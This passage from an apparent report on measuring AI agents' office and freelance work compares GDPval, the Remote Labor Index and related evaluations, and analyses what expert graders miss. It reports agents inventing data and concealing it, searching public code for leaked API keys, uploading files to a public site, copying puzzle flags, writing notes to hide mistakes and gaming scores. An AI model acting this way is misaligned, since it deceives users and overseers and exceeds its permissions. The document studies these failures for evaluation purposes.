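Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement on a sample of projects reached at least 85%. They report that with the final instructions, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation rate. But no agent at launch had an automation rate above 2.5%, and when nearly all deliverables are rejected, evaluators can agree this often without examining the work.

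Another illustration shows how little agreement the figure requires. Suppose each evaluator accepts a share $p$ of projects at random and rejects the rest. Two evaluators agree when both accept or both reject, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.944 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.029$$

Evaluators who accepted 2.9% of projects at random would thus match the published agreement figure. The real evaluators surely did better than chance, since they could see that files were corrupt or videos too short, but the agreement figure does not show this.

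Evaluators in the same study also compared pairs of AI deliverables with each other. Their agreement on these pairs is more informative because the verdicts are less one-sided. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. They preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, and the other disagreements involved a tie.

The best evidence for the automation rate comes from two audits. In the first, the researchers re-examined every acceptance, so few of the reported successes are likely to be evaluators' mistakes. In the second, two of the researchers looked for wrongful rejections by evaluating a random agent's work on each of 50 random projects, and found none. If a share $q$ of all verdicts were wrongful rejections, the probability of finding none in 50 would be $(1-q)^{50}$. This probability is 5% when $q$ is 5.8%, so the researchers could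 say with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of verdicts were wrongful rejections.

That 5.8% limit is low for most purposes but high compared with the automation rate. The best agent passed six of the 240 projects, and 5.8% of 240 is about 14. The audit therefore does not rule out true success rates several points above the published ones, although it gives no reason to expect them. By the same formula, the bankers' result of zero out of 172 is compatible with a true share of sendable files of up to 1.7%, or slightly more because some bankers rated the same file.

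The success rate has since risen. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the rise from 2.5% took eight months. The Center for AI Safety still has human evaluators judge every deliverable. Evaluators who accepted 16.1% of projects at random would agree only 73% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would now be impressive. But in July 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard page still gave the agreement figure from launch. Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that agreement would fall as agents' work became more complex, and suggested more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations to counter this. Checking every acceptance also takes more work now, because the best agent has nearly 40 accepted deliverables instead of six.

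The bankers agreed less well than a simple percentage would suggest. Lau and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as acceptable, and a second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a file acceptable if the first banker had done so. As an illustration, if 13% of ratings are acceptable overall, the second banker would accept roughly 35% of the files the first accepted and 10% of those the first rejected. The two would then agree on about 83% of files, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.26. Lau and colleagues also report agreement "well below 50%" where one banker had given a good rating.

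Bankers agreed much more when grading single criteria. Two of them independently marked 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks as met or not met and agreed on 84.6%, with a kappa of 0.69. It is easier to agree on whether a table has the right total than on whether to send the file, but bankers have to decide whether to send it in their actual work.

### Whether graders know which file is the AI's

Patwardhan and colleagues left off labels and removed model names from GDPval's file names, but they did not change the style or content of the deliverables, and they concede that graders may have recognised some of the models. An expert who graded several tasks could learn to recognise a model by its style or its faults. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares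 until the researchers changed its instructions, and Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files.

Graders should mark a file down for black squares, because a client would object to them too. But the comparison is unfair if a grader recognises a file as AI work and then judges the rest of it more harshly or more kindly than a colleague's work. An experiment could measure this bias by labelling files at random, so that some graders see the professional's file marked as AI work. None of the three groups reports such a test, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

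In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators know which deliverable is the human's, because they use it as the example of a successful project. Their training also covers common faults of AI work, such as unreadable text in images or a building that changes shape between views. This helps them find real defects quickly, but it may also make them search the agent's files harder than they would search a freelancer's, which would lower the automation rate. The audit of 50 projects only partly addresses this concern, because the two researchers who did it compared the same human and AI files and had helped design the test.

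The bankers also knew they were grading AI work, since one of their questions was whether they would start from scratch or "work from the AI's output". Lau and colleagues ran a separate blind comparison, in which bankers chose between two deliverables without knowing which model had made each. It covered 48 pairs from GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 and 30 from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hiding the names prevents a banker from favouring a familiar brand, but both files came from AI models, so the comparison cannot show whether bankers grade AI work more harshly than human work.

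Blind grading is better for finding out whether the agent's file is as good as the analyst's, but an open evaluation, in which graders know the source, may better predict whether the sales director will use it. Like those graders, she will know that an agent made her forecast, and she may check it more carefully for that reason or trust it less than it deserves.

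## What the scores show and why they differ so much

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval and an automation rate of 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Graders who recognise AI work may be biased for or against it, but such bias is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### GDPval since September 2025

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The table shows the headline scores OpenAI published at launch and for three later models.

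| Date | Model | Win-or-tie rate | Tested by | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | OpenAI | Human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | OpenAI | Human experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | OpenAI | Unclear |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | OpenAI | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) credits the December figure to "expert human judges". *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) does not identify the graders for GPT-5.5, which matters because AI judges can overrate newer models. The 83.0% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, and The Next Web (2026) reported it on 5 March. OpenAI printed that score next to GPT-5.2's 70.9%, so it presumably considers the two comparable, but experts may not have graded both.

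Ties account for more than half of the rise in win-or-tie rate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 won 35.5% of its comparisons and tied about 3%, while GPT-5.2 won 49.8% and tied about 21%. OpenAI does not explain why graders declared so many more ties. Graders may have found better work harder to distinguish from the professional's, or their instructions may have changed. GPT-5.2 is clearly the better model, since it lost 29% of its comparisons and GPT-5 lost 61%. But when 21% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each have a win-or-tie rate of about 61%. GPT-5.2's rate of about 71% was therefore about 10 points above parity, rather than the 21 points it would be if parity were 50%.

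The latest models have similar scores, except for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. If these scores still come from the 220 public tasks, chance differences in which tasks were included could move a score near 84% by up to about five points either way. The order of the other three models may therefore be partly due to chance, but Gemini's gap is too large to explain this way.

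OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the results tables on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, did not include a GDPval score. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own test of the model on GDPval tasks and reported that Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns make a model quicker to use, but turn counts don't measure whether its files were better than a professional's.

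### The Remote Labor Index since October 2025

On the Remote Labor Index, where humans still do all the grading, Manus had the best score in October 2025, at 2.5%. In late July 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard had Claude Fable 5 first with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The best earlier result was 4.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

In early July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, the same figure as in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Center and Scale AI now both report 15.8% without explaining the change. The new figure matches 38 of 240 projects, but no whole number out of 240 gives 16.1%, so the earlier figure may have come from a slightly smaller set.

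The rise from 2.5% is partly due to a better setup for the agents. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety gave agents $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The Center also added a critic, a second agent that checks the files against the brief and sends them back until it approves them or the money runs out. The Center reports that the critic improves results, but not by how much, and it doesn't report how the 2025 agents would have done under the new conditions.

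The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both ran in the same scaffold, although Fable 5 had three times the budget. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, a difference probably too large to be luck. Scale AI publishes no margin of error for the pass rates, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's rate could be off by nearly five percentage points either way.

### Why the agents' work lost

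Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written explanations for preferring the human's file and assigned each loss one main reason. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. Delivering a PDF when the sales director asked for a spreadsheet would count as this kind of failure. GPT-5 had the fewest such failures and lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as text running off a slide. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so least often.

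Claude had the best overall score, even though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude was strongest in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on plain text. Graders may have given appearance a lot of weight, but layout is also part of the job in a slide deck or a PDF.

Some of the formatting errors were easy to prevent. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for mistakes before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by five percentage points, a modest gain for a model that lost mainly on formatting, but most of its PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

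For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations and recorded every type of fault that evaluators had mentioned:

- Poor quality: 45.6%
- Incomplete work: 35.7%
- Corrupted or unusable files: 17.6%
- Inconsistencies between files: 14.8%

Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes. The shares of deliverables with each fault add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults, so they aren't directly comparable with GDPval's shares, which count one reason per failure. They may also understate how often the quality was poor, because evaluators who found a corrupt file could stop there without judging the design.

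These counts describe the agents of 2025, and the Center published no new ones with its July results. Its examples suggest that some of the remaining faults are subtler. One brief asked for an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. The Center judged that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it shows would be accepted as finished work.

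Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when checking means watching a video or playing a game. The GPT-5 experiment supports this explanation for documents, since telling the model to look at the finished pages was enough to improve its score.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for agents

On GDPval, win rates are highest for tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they fall steadily as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success rates in July 2026 were flat or slightly higher for tasks that had taken a human longer.

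The Center for AI Safety concludes that time-horizon analysis does not work for the Remote Labor Index. This method rates a model by the longest tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person, so it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center argues that this assumption holds in some fields, such as coding, but not across very different kinds of work. Current models can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet they can produce some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours.

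Mixing different kinds of work can also hide a real effect of length. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 short projects and 100 long ones, with these invented results:

| | 3D design | Coding | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 8 of 80 passed (10%) | 8 of 20 passed (40%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| Long projects | 2 of 40 passed (5%) | 18 of 60 passed (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Longer projects are harder in both fields, but the overall rate rises with length because more of the long projects involve coding. The opposite could be happening in GDPval if its longest tasks come mostly from occupations whose work is difficult for models. Patwardhan and colleagues' breakdown by time does not separate the occupations, so it doesn't show that length itself makes a task harder for a model.

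The flat trend on the Remote Labor Index is also based on few successes. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects, which is about four per group if they are split into four groups by length. A moderate decline could easily go unnoticed in numbers that small, so it is safer to conclude that human time predicts success poorly on these projects than that it has no effect.

### Explaining the gap

Three OpenAI models have published scores on both evaluations:

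| Model | GDPval, win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The settings weren't identical (GPT-5.2, for example, used more reasoning effort on GDPval), but most of the gap must come from the evaluations rather than the models. Both groups document how their tests work, and the Remote Labor Index has longer projects, other fields and file types, a different standard for success, and different graders and scaffolds. Neither group has changed one of these while keeping the rest the same, so how much each contributes has to be inferred.

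The best-supported explanation for the differences in scores is the kind of work tested. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts. Agents did badly in architecture and game development, which require them to look at or try out what they have made. Such visual work makes up much of the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out content writing. GDPval also includes some technical drawings, audio and video, but Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as mostly work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Results also vary widely within GDPval. The strongest models were close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

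File types probably contribute as well, but they are hard to separate from the kind of work. If an agent fails a product design project because it can't build a usable 3D model, the failure could be attributed to either the field or the file type. Project length probably matters less, because it is a poor predictor of success within the Remote Labor Index.

The added requirement that a client find the work acceptable is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 passed only 1.7% of freelance projects. GDPval's data suggest that acceptability was often easier to achieve than matching the human's work. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 files that had lost to the human's, they rated them unfit for use only about 29% of the time, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If every file that won or tied was also usable, about 82% of GPT-5's files would have passed a test of usability alone,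 compared with the 39% that won or tied. Nobody checked whether the winning files were usable, so 82% may be too high. Standards also differ between fields, and the investment bankers in BankerToolBench were much harsher.

Overly strict graders can't explain much of the gap either, unless the researchers who checked them were equally strict. The launch audit's upper limit for wrongful rejections was 5.8% of verdicts. Adding that to GPT-5.2's 2.5% would give 8.3%, still more than 60 points below its GDPval score. The audit is weaker evidence about the newer agents, whose work is harder to judge.

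The scaffold affects both scores, but its effect is far smaller than the gap between them. GPT-5 passed 1.7% of freelance projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop, a difference of two projects. GPT-5.5 passed only 6.3% in July 2026, even with a desktop with professional software and a critic to check its work.

A direct test would have GDPval's experts compare agents' freelance projects with the human versions, or have the Remote Labor Index's evaluators judge GDPval files by their own, stricter standard. If GPT-5.5 still scored high on GDPval tasks under that standard, the kind of work would be the main cause of the gap. If its score fell sharply, the threshold or the graders would matter more than the present evidence suggests.

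### When agents have to find the context themselves

Two evaluations from 2026 make the agent find the context itself instead of giving it a full brief. In AA-Briefcase, published in June, the best model met all the criteria on 3% of tasks. In GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published later that year, the best score was 12%.

Both evaluations score work against criteria rather than against a human's work. A result of 3% therefore doesn't mean a professional would have done better on the other 97% of tasks, because a professional might also have missed a criterion on many of them.

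Requiring every criterion also produces low scores from fairly good work. As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose a task has 30 criteria and an agent has an 89% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

$$0.89^{30} \approx 0.03$$

So an agent could get nearly 90% of the details right and still score 3%. Whether such work is useful depends on which details are wrong. The sales director could quickly add a missing date to the memo, but an agent that had built the forecast on last year's order records would have to start again.

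The low scores are consistent with GPT-5's weaker results on GDPval's shortened prompts, but they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the context. To measure that, researchers would have to give both agents and professionals two versions of each task, one with the relevant files already picked out and one where they have to find them.

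## What expert graders miss

An agent that has to find its own context can pick the wrong file, and a grader may never notice. If the agent builds a quarterly forecast on last year's order records, the workbook will look correct until somebody checks it against this year's records. Win rates, automation rates and criterion scores can reflect only the faults that graders notice.

A blind spot is something that affects the work's value but that graders cannot see or do not look for when grading. The table gives an example of each kind of blind spot from the sales director's forecast.

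| Blind spot | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Error beneath a polished surface | A formula counts returned goods as sales | Recalculating from the order records |
| Presentation that sways the verdict | Clean charts make a weak growth assumption look well founded | Grading the content without the layout |
| Effect that appears only in use | The workbook breaks when someone adds the next quarter | Using the file |
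| Convention the whole profession shares | Analysts always give one figure and no range | A grader from outside the profession, or later sales |
| Conduct during the work | The agent uploaded the order records to a public website | A log of the agent's actions |

A grader with more time would probably find the wrong formula but still wouldn't detect the upload, because the workbook is identical with or without it.

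### Wrong formulas and invented figures

A grader can see crooked columns in a spreadsheet at a glance, but cells normally show results and hide the formulas, so the grader has to trace a number to its source to know whether it is right. GDPval's graders had the reference files and could have traced any figure. But a grader's first comparison on a task covered at least two deliverables and took only about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the work, so few graders can have checked everything.

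In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues show how agents produce errors of this kind. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three freelancers for each, 48 in total. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source scaffold OpenHands with two different models. The researchers recorded every action, along with screenshots of the human workers' screens. To compare how people and agents worked, they used a language model to divide the recordings into steps and give each step a goal. Programs checked the results at several points in each task. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans', although most agents carried on to the end.

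An agent asked to copy data from scanned bills into a spreadsheet could not read the images, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered a finished Excel file. It never mentioned making them up, even in its recorded reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from the annual reports the user supplied, so it searched the web for copies instead. Those reports are public, so using the copies may have done no harm. But if the sales director's own order records were hard to read, anything the agent found online would be the wrong data.

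An empty spreadsheet would fail at once, while one full of invented amounts looks complete. A grader who compared a single amount with its bill would still discover that the whole column was false. Partial invention is harder to find. If a share $f$ of the figures is invented and the grader checks $k$ of them at random, the probability of missing the problem is

$$(1-f)^k$$

With one invented figure in 20 and ten checks, it is 60%.

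Wang and colleagues describe fabrication as common, but 64 runs by 2025 agents can't establish how often current agents do it. Fabrication does still happen, though. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report on incidents OpenAI disclosed, describes an unreleased model that failed to retrieve some revenue data in May 2026, invented the values, and claimed they came from the website the user had named.

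GDPval's error counts leave out any error that a grader overlooked, because Patwardhan and colleagues took the reasons for each loss from the graders' written explanations. GPT-5 had few accuracy errors by this count, which may mean that it made few or that the graders missed more of them.

### How many planted errors people find

Researchers can measure what inspectors miss by planting known errors in a file. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko gave 60 business students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, and in groups of three they found 83%.

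If each student had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three students would together find

$$1 - 0.37^3 \approx 95\%$$

The groups did worse than that, probably because some errors were hard for everyone to see. Using three graders per file, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, therefore helps less than it might seem. The graders also vote separately, so two who miss a wrong formula outvote the one who finds it.

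Experienced analysts might find more errors than Panko's students did, but the students only had to look for errors, while GDPval's graders also have to weigh structure, style and relevance. Patwardhan and colleagues report no test with planted errors, so nobody knows what share of errors GDPval's graders catch. Such a test would be fairly cheap. The researchers could change one formula in some of the deliverables and count how many graders mention it. They should also plant errors of the kind agents make, such as an invented but plausible amount, which may be harder to spot than a person's typing mistake.

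A small model shows why the catch rate matters. Suppose a share $e$ of deliverables has a serious error and graders catch it in a share $d$ of those files. They reject the files in which they catch an error and accept all the others. The share of accepted files that are flawed is then

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + 1 - e}$$

If 30 of 100 files have a serious error and graders catch half of those files, they accept 15 flawed files and 70 sound ones, so about 18% of the accepted files are flawed. If graders caught errors at the rate of Panko's individual students, the share would be 14%, and at the rate of his groups it would be 7%. Panko's figures are rates per error, so graders would be more likely to reject a file with several serious errors than these rates imply.

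The model also applies to the human professionals' files, which contain errors too. If graders overlook errors equally often in AI and human files, the win rate may still be a fair comparison, but it won't show how many winning files are safe to use. The Remote Labor Index protects better against overlooked errors because the researchers examined every accepted project a second time. If the second look also caught half of the remaining errors, the flawed share in the example would fall from 18% to about 10%. The improvement would be smaller if some errors were hard for everyone to see.

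### What better formatting is worth

Graders see a file's layout before they check its contents. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional formatting made readers trust a worker's expertise and find the work more credible. That trust is often reasonable with human work, since someone who formats a document carefully has probably been careful with the figures too. The inference is weaker for an agent, which can fill a tidy table with invented amounts. An agent can also generate an attractive picture and present it as a "render" of a 3D model that looks different, and AI judges are prone to miss the substitution.

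An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues helps show how much appearance affects a win rate. They told GPT-5 to check images of its files before submitting them, write programs to detect blank pages and similar faults, compare its files with the request, and open each file to make sure it worked. If any check failed, the model had to fix the problem and start again. The researchers also told it which fonts to use and limited its covering message to four sentences.

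Nearly all agents then inspected their work, the black squares disappeared from GPT-5's PDFs, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

Some of that gain is real. The sales director can't present a chart that runs off the slide, and a black square may cover a number she needs. Comparing the files with the request could also catch a missing memo, which is much more than a cosmetic fault.

None of the steps in the published prompt requires the model to recalculate a figure or trace one to its source. The detailed instructions are nearly all about appearance, file formats and completeness, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe the prompt as encouraging rigorous checks for correctness. The five-point gain is therefore poor evidence that the model's forecasts or legal arguments improved. A win rate also counts a comparison won by fixing a slide the same as one won by fixing the analysis,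 even though a person could often fix the slide in a few minutes.

Removing the black squares could have made the verdicts more or less accurate. It let graders reach the right verdict where GPT-5's analysis was already better than the professional's, but where the analysis was worse, the cleaner layout may have led some graders to overlook that. Patwardhan and colleagues do not separate the two cases. One way to do so would be to give new graders only the text and figures from both versions of GPT-5's files, in the same plain layout. If the files that won only after the change were as accurate as the professionals' files, most of the gain would be real.

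Grading work only with its layout removed would be a mistake, but separate grades for content and presentation would let a buyer decide how much each matters to her.

### Faults that appear only in use

A grader usually looks at a file once, on one computer, while the client may use it for months and in different places. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to design a landing page, the first page visitors see on a company's website. Two-thirds of the human workers made pages that adapt to phones and tablets, while all the agents' pages suited only laptops. Each task had three freelancers, so two-thirds presumably means two people, and the comparison is weak evidence of how often agents make this mistake. Still, a grader could miss it, because both kinds of page may look equally good on a laptop even though visitors with phones will have trouble with the agents' version.

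A grader can catch faults that inspection misses by using the deliverable as the client would. She can open a web page on a phone, add another quarter's records to a sales forecast and see whether the totals still work, or ask a colleague who has never seen a set of slides to present them. These checks take longer than looking at a file, and the grader needs to know how the client will use the work, which the brief may not explain. Even then, she can't tell whether customers will buy what the forecast predicts.

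Graders who see only the finished files also miss the work people do to make an AI's output reliable. Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use any tools they liked, and 24.5% of the human recordings involved AI. Workers who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Workers who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent extra time checking and debugging. This slowdown is weak evidence about AI in general, because the study's percentages imply only about three such recordings, and Wang and colleagues suggest that less skilled workers may be more likely to hand over a whole task.

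### Conventions the whole profession shares

In GDPval, people from one occupation write the request, make the reference deliverable, review the task and grade the results. They know what good work looks like, but they may also share a bad habit. Suppose financial analysts usually forecast a single sales figure and leave out the range of likely results. The request will probably ask for one figure, and the reference will contain one. An agent that adds a range may even lose the comparison because its memo is longer, although the range would have shown the board how uncertain the forecast is.

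The graders would agree with each other about this, so their agreement would not expose the problem. To see why, suppose each grader's mark is the true quality of the work plus a bias $b$ that the whole profession shares and a personal error that varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $n$ graders make their personal errors independently, the average squared error of their mean mark is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

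Suppose graders share a bias of $b = 2$ points on a ten-point scale, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 3$. One grader's typical error is then $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6 points. Averaging nine graders reduces it to about 2.2 points, but it stays above 2 however many graders are added. Inter-rater agreement depends only on $\sigma$, because the shared bias cancels out when graders' marks are compared.

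Training graders can make this harder to notice. Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions until evaluators agreed. This reduces personal differences, but every evaluator will repeat any mistake in the instructions.

There is little direct evidence about how much shared conventions distort grades on deliverables, but a study of agents' compliance with the law suggests where to look. According to Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law*, the Dutch nonprofit Aithos Research Foundation gave agents simulated workplace tasks that they could finish only by breaking EU rules. These included selling premium services to vulnerable customers and inferring employees' emotional states from their emails. No model ever refused either task. An experienced salesperson grading the sales messages might consider only whether they were persuasive and followed the instructions, while a lawyer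 would object to the task itself. Aithos didn't test graders, so this is a guess.

Evaluators could add a grader with a different interest in the work, such as the board member who reads the forecast or an auditor who has to sign off on the accounts. These graders would miss technical faults that an analyst sees, so they can't replace the experts. Evaluators could also check forecasts more directly by giving agents and analysts records from a past year and comparing their forecasts with the sales that followed, as long as the agents could not look up those sales.

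### Conduct that leaves no trace in the file

In one incident Mediafax describes, several OpenAI agents were working together on an Excel workbook. They could not open each other's local files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service where the others could download it. OpenAI partly blamed a faulty file set-up, which it repaired, and later switched off live internet access during training. A grader would have seen only an ordinary workbook. If it had contained the sales director's order records, her company would have exposed its customers' purchases to strangers.

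The model that invented revenue data had also broken rules beforehand. It searched public code for API keys that other people had accidentally left there. These keys are passwords that let programs use online services. One key worked but did not give the model the data it needed. OpenAI describes these as individual cases and warns against using them to estimate how often models behave this way.

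Conduct also seems to differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models bypass the rules to get a higher score without completing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These test scenarios may be quite unlike ordinary office work, so an employer shouldn't expect the same rates. But with differences this large, two agents could deliver equally good files and still pose very different risks.

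Grading only the deliverable can reward bad conduct. An agent that refuses an unlawful task has no file to submit, so it loses to one that goes ahead. In Aithos's tests, the most compliant model, Claude Opus 4.7, obeyed the law in 54% of cases, compared with 38% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No agent could finish these tasks lawfully, so the figures don't show how often agents break the law in normal work. Safety filters similarly lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which includes a second ranking that leaves out the three fields where the filters sometimes intervene.

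The obvious remedy is to examine the record of what the agent did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, used a tool to review transcripts of agents attempting Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. An agent solves each puzzle by finding a secret piece of text called a flag. The reviewers found that agents had searched the web for published solutions and in some cases copied the flag from them. A copied flag is identical to one found by solving the puzzle, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed the copying.

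The record of an agent's work can also be hard to review. When Wang and colleagues' software divided the agents' work into steps, its labels often repeated the user's instructions. In the case of the invented bills, it labelled the step as extracting data from receipts when the agent was making up five entries. A reviewer has to look at the actions themselves, because a summary can contain the same false claim as the deliverable.

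An agent may also write misleading notes for itself. On long tasks, agents summarise their progress so that they can continue from the summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used these summaries to tell its next instance to hide mistakes. In one case, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and admit it only if the user asked. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected this type of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. The summaries revealed the concealment, but a client who receives only the finished file would not see them.

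### What happens when training removes the visible errors

Training a model on experts' grades will tend to remove the errors that graders penalize. Its effect on the errors they miss depends on how the model learns to avoid the ones they notice.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 files have a serious error. Suppose graders always see 15 of these errors and never see the other 15. A model might learn to avoid the visible errors by doing the work properly, or to cover them up, for example by filling a gap in the data with invented values. The table shows both extremes.

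| | Before training | Visible errors repaired | Visible errors covered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound files | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Files with a visible error | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Files with a hidden error | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Files that graders accept | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Flawed share of accepted files | 18% | 15% | 30% |

In both cases, the acceptance rate rises from 85% to 100%. If the model repairs its errors, clients get 15 more sound files, and the work they accept is slightly more reliable. If it covers them up, clients get no more sound files than before, and the share of accepted files that are flawed rises to 30%. The graders' catch rate $d$ falls from 50% to zero either way, so a catch rate measured before training would overstate how well graders catch flaws afterwards.

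Real training would probably produce a mixture of repairing errors and covering them up. Repair is often the easiest way to satisfy a grader, especially when the model can do the work. Training is more likely to encourage covering up when the model can't, as with the agent that could not read the bills. Wang and colleagues suspect that training may encourage fabrication when it rewards a model for producing an output without any check on the steps or the quality. Expert grades are a better reward because experts catch some fabrications, but the same incentive remains in the parts of the work they don't check.

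Since the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the model repaired its errors or concealed them, someone has to examine a random sample of the accepted files much more thoroughly, consulting the agent's log and tracing every important figure to its source. In the example, checking 100 accepted files would reveal about 15 flawed ones if the model had repaired its errors and about 30 if it had concealed them, a difference usually too large to be luck. If each check took as long as the original task, 100 files would take about 670 hours, roughly a third of the expert time that GDPval's comparisons need for a single model.

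## Rubrics and AI judges in place of experts

Expert grading is too slow for much of what developers want to do with it. Testing one model on GDPval's public tasks takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions. Training can require far more grades. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 112,686 office tasks built for training agents. At an hour per task, one expert working full time would need about 54 years to grade a single attempt at each.

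Developers therefore often use an AI judge to grade deliverables. Some ask the judge which of two deliverables is better, as GDPval asks its experts. Others have experts write a rubric for each task, and the judge checks each deliverable against it.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate their experts' comparisons. It opens the files in an isolated computing environment and chooses the model's deliverable, the human's, or a tie. They measured the grader's agreement with experts using the same formula they used for pairs of experts, replacing the second expert's verdict with the grader's.

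The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 51%, as in the earlier illustration, the grader's improvement over chance was only about three quarters of the experts'.

These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often could not grade them or was likely to grade them badly. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Missing fonts also made some human deliverables look different from what a client would see. Patwardhan and colleagues made the grader public but still recommend human experts for grading.

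The grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which models often favoured their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work, but the grader fell further short of the experts' agreement rate on OpenAI's models than on other companies' models. Self-preference would explain that, but so would scoring OpenAI's files too low, because an agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the errors.

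### Rubrics that an AI applies

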